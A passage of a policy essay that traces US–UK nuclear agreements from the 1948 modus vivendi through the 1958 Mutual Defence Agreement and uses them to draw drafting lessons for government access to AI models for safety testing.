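This time the administration consulted Congress first. Lovett reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947) that the committee, including Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, had been "entirely sympathetic" to the negotiating plan.

The result was the *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948, a working arrangement between the United States, Britain and Canada. It ended Britain's say over the use of the bomb. The United States would get all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, plus 250 tons already on the way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile would leave the country. In return, the three governments would exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed.

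Lovett (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948) told the committee that "all embarrassing political provisions" were gone. He called the information exchange "heavily loaded in our favor" and added, "We stand to learn more than we give." He had reason to exaggerate to the people who had demanded these changes, but Arneson's later internal account confirms that the Americans consistently got most of the ore.

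The British negotiators had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of the stockpile. According to Lovett, they gave way after the Americans argued that nobody in the West could feel secure if US bomb production slowed. Britain relied on American protection, so it could not easily withhold uranium from American bombs.

The three governments recorded the arrangement in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body set up at Quebec. Lovett's lawyers told him that an arrangement in this form would not need Senate approval. The British had proposed using the committee's minutes in April 1946, but the Americans refused because they thought they would still have to register the agreement with the UN. By 1948 the Americans may have worried less about the UN talks, and the terms had become much better for them.

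### A promise Truman would not write down

Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, after Truman seemed to say at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb in the Korean War. On 7 December, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records that Truman refused, because a worthless promise "wasn't made any better by writing it down".

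The promise lasted about a day. Before the meeting, Truman's officials had advised him not to make any commitment that would restrict the United States. On 8 December they reminded him why Congress had wanted the Quebec clause removed, and Arneson drafted weaker language for the public statement, in which Truman expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

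Britain later secured a narrower right than the Quebec clause, which had applied to every American bomb. *A matter of joint decision*, a study of the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, describes how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces carrying American warheads. It also notes that successive presidents and prime ministers reaffirmed these procedures.

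### Why the 1958 agreement lasted

The Mutual Defence Agreement began with a change in American law, so the officials who handed over secrets were doing what Congress had authorised. It is a treaty in international law, but in American law it is an executive agreement that Congress could have blocked.

This makes it unusual among agreements that have lasted. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that agreements approved by the Senate as treaties last longer than executive agreements, probably because a president has to give up more politically to get them approved. Koremenos (2019) notes that Nyarko measures durability by whether an agreement remains on the official US list of treaties in force. An agreement could stay on that list long after anyone had stopped using it. Still, the British case suggests that Congress's involvement can matter more than the Senate's two-thirds vote.

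Publication helped too. The governments published the main agreement, though some technical details remained secret, so a new president could read what his predecessor had signed without asking London for a photograph of it. A footnote to a record by Bundy and Makins shows that the Quebec Agreement also eventually appeared in the official American treaty series, but by then it had been defunct for years.

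The exchanges were specific, and the governments revised them as their needs changed. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) counts ten amendments since 1958 and calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind the United States has with any country. Some amendments were very short. In 2004, the UK and US governments extended the transfer of materials and equipment by replacing the year "2004" with "2014". Officials in both countries therefore had regular occasions to renew the arrangement, and by then many of them depended on it for their work.

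The United States benefits as well. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, Biden (2024) asked Congress to support the latest changes. He cited Britain's commitment of nuclear forces to NATO and concluded that helping to maintain them served the American national interest. The amendment also made the naval reactor provisions reciprocal, so Britain can now send such equipment and information to the United States.

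That amendment removed the last expiry date. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the aim was to make the whole agreement "enduring". Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024) complains that the key changes passed without debate, although the House of Lords, which could not block them, did discuss them. It quotes David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, as saying the idea was to put the agreement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity".

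An agreement without an end date can still leave each side a lot of freedom. In the amended text published by the UK government, the supplier of a naval reactor "may" sell it, or "may authorize" a company to do so, on terms acceptable to the supplier. OpenAI's memorandum with Britain also relies on "may". Since 1958 the two governments have kept supplying each other largely because they wanted to, and the agreement's main legal effect has been to make that lawful.

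### Dependence, and how much influence it bought

The agreement did not protect Britain from every American change of mind. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration agreed to supply Skybolt, a nuclear missile for British bombers, and Britain gave up developing its own long-range missile. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in 1962. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and secured Polaris submarine missiles instead. Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* describes the resulting Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 as a supplement to the 1958 arrangements.

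Britain eventually got a better weapon, but only after a crisis in which it had no good alternative. Today it builds its own submarines and warheads and draws its Trident missiles from a stock held in the United States. Norton-Taylor (2024) argues that the latest amendment makes the British arsenal permanently dependent on Washington.

Historians disagree about how much influence Britain gained in return. Baylis emphasises the people on both sides who wanted the partnership. *Anglo-American Nuclear Weapons Cooperation After the Nassau Conference* reports that the American government thought the British deterrent had some political value within the alliance but "no military or political significance in itself". Ashton, in *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War*, finds that both governments spoke of "interdependence", but Macmillan's meant a partnership and Kennedy's meant more central control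 of the alliance. Baylis and Eames subtitled their later history, *Sharing Nuclear Secrets* (2023), "Trust, Mistrust, and Ambiguity".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as influence, since a junior partner can have secure supply and still have little control over what its supplier does. Britain certainly obtained technology that Washington gave to hardly anyone else. There is much less evidence that this gave it a say in American decisions, and it never recovered the veto it lost in 1948.

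### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The two governments call themselves "Participants" and write mostly about what they "intend" to do, which is the usual language of a non-binding text. Near the end, they write that the memorandum "is not intended to constitute or create any legally binding obligations". Neither government has to spend anything, and either can leave on 180 days' notice if they cannot agree on a date.

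Another clause, which caused more trouble, makes the memorandum operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. Several deadlines run from that date, including six months to set up a working group of ministers. A trade dispute could therefore hold up the whole programme without either side breaking a promise.

Talks on the UK-US tech deal broke down in December 2025 over food standards, online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax. They restarted in February 2026. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) describes the deal's revival as partial and reports that by late October the two governments had settled neither the tax nor the online safety dispute.

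Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of large technology companies' revenue from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The Trump administration threatened countries with such taxes with 100% tariffs and warned Britain that this was "not a bluff". In August the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). So Britain may end up changing its tax law in exchange for a non-binding technology deal.

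Companies had announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, and some of that has also been withdrawn. Microsoft has reportedly pulled out of the Loughton supercomputer project, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, still recommended the American deal in June as a model for one with the EU, according to Martuscelli's *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026).

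The memorandum did not protect British testing either. The two governments said in it that they intended AISI and its American counterpart to work more closely and exchange staff, but the White House still made its request of September 2026. For most of the year in between, the companies kept giving AISI early access under memoranda that were no more binding than the one between the governments. On this evidence, a weak agreement between governments is no better than a weak agreement with a company, and it may be worse if it depends on a trade deal.

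Defence cooperation has been easier to separate from the trade dispute. In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, including the protection of critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). The partnership is too new to judge, but the governments evidently did not wait for an agreement on digital taxes before announcing it.

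### What a company could copy

A company could copy the drafting of the 1958 agreement fairly easily. It could name the models it will share, the body that will receive them and what that body may use them for, and it could publish the terms. Both sides should keep signed copies in their institutions' files, since a chief executive's private understanding with a minister could disappear as easily as Roosevelt's did.

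Regular renewal is possible too, but ten-year terms would be harder for a company than for a state. The United States was certain to still exist in 1968, but within ten years an AI developer might have a new owner or have stopped making frontier models. Shorter terms with fixed review dates would be more realistic.

Mutual use is harder to write into a contract. American weapons scientists and naval engineers have their own reasons to keep the nuclear exchange going. A developer would have similar reasons if its engineers relied on AISI's tests to find faults before each release, but the launch of Mythos 5.1 suggests they do not yet.

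Only a state can supply the legal authority. Congress removed a prohibition in 1958, which no developer can do for its customers. A company can apply for an export licence, but the government that grants it can usually revoke it. Standing permission for Britain to use American models would be closer to the Mutual Defence Agreement if Congress wrote it into law, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

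Governments can also choose to keep a technology agreement separate from their other disputes, as Lovett did with uranium and Marshall aid. A deal with a company such as OpenAI already has some of this protection, because the company does not negotiate over unrelated issues such as food standards. The protection lasts only until the US government restricts exports for its own reasons.

Britain also entered the 1958 negotiations with a bomb of its own, which no agreement had given it. Margaret Gowing, the official historian, found that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well established at the time of Quebec. British scientists learnt a great deal at Los Alamos before the exchange closed. The consent clause was gone by the time Congress reopened the exchange in 1958, but the Americans could not take back that knowledge. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, had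 gone on to lead the design of the British bomb, and that bomb qualified Britain for the reopened exchange.
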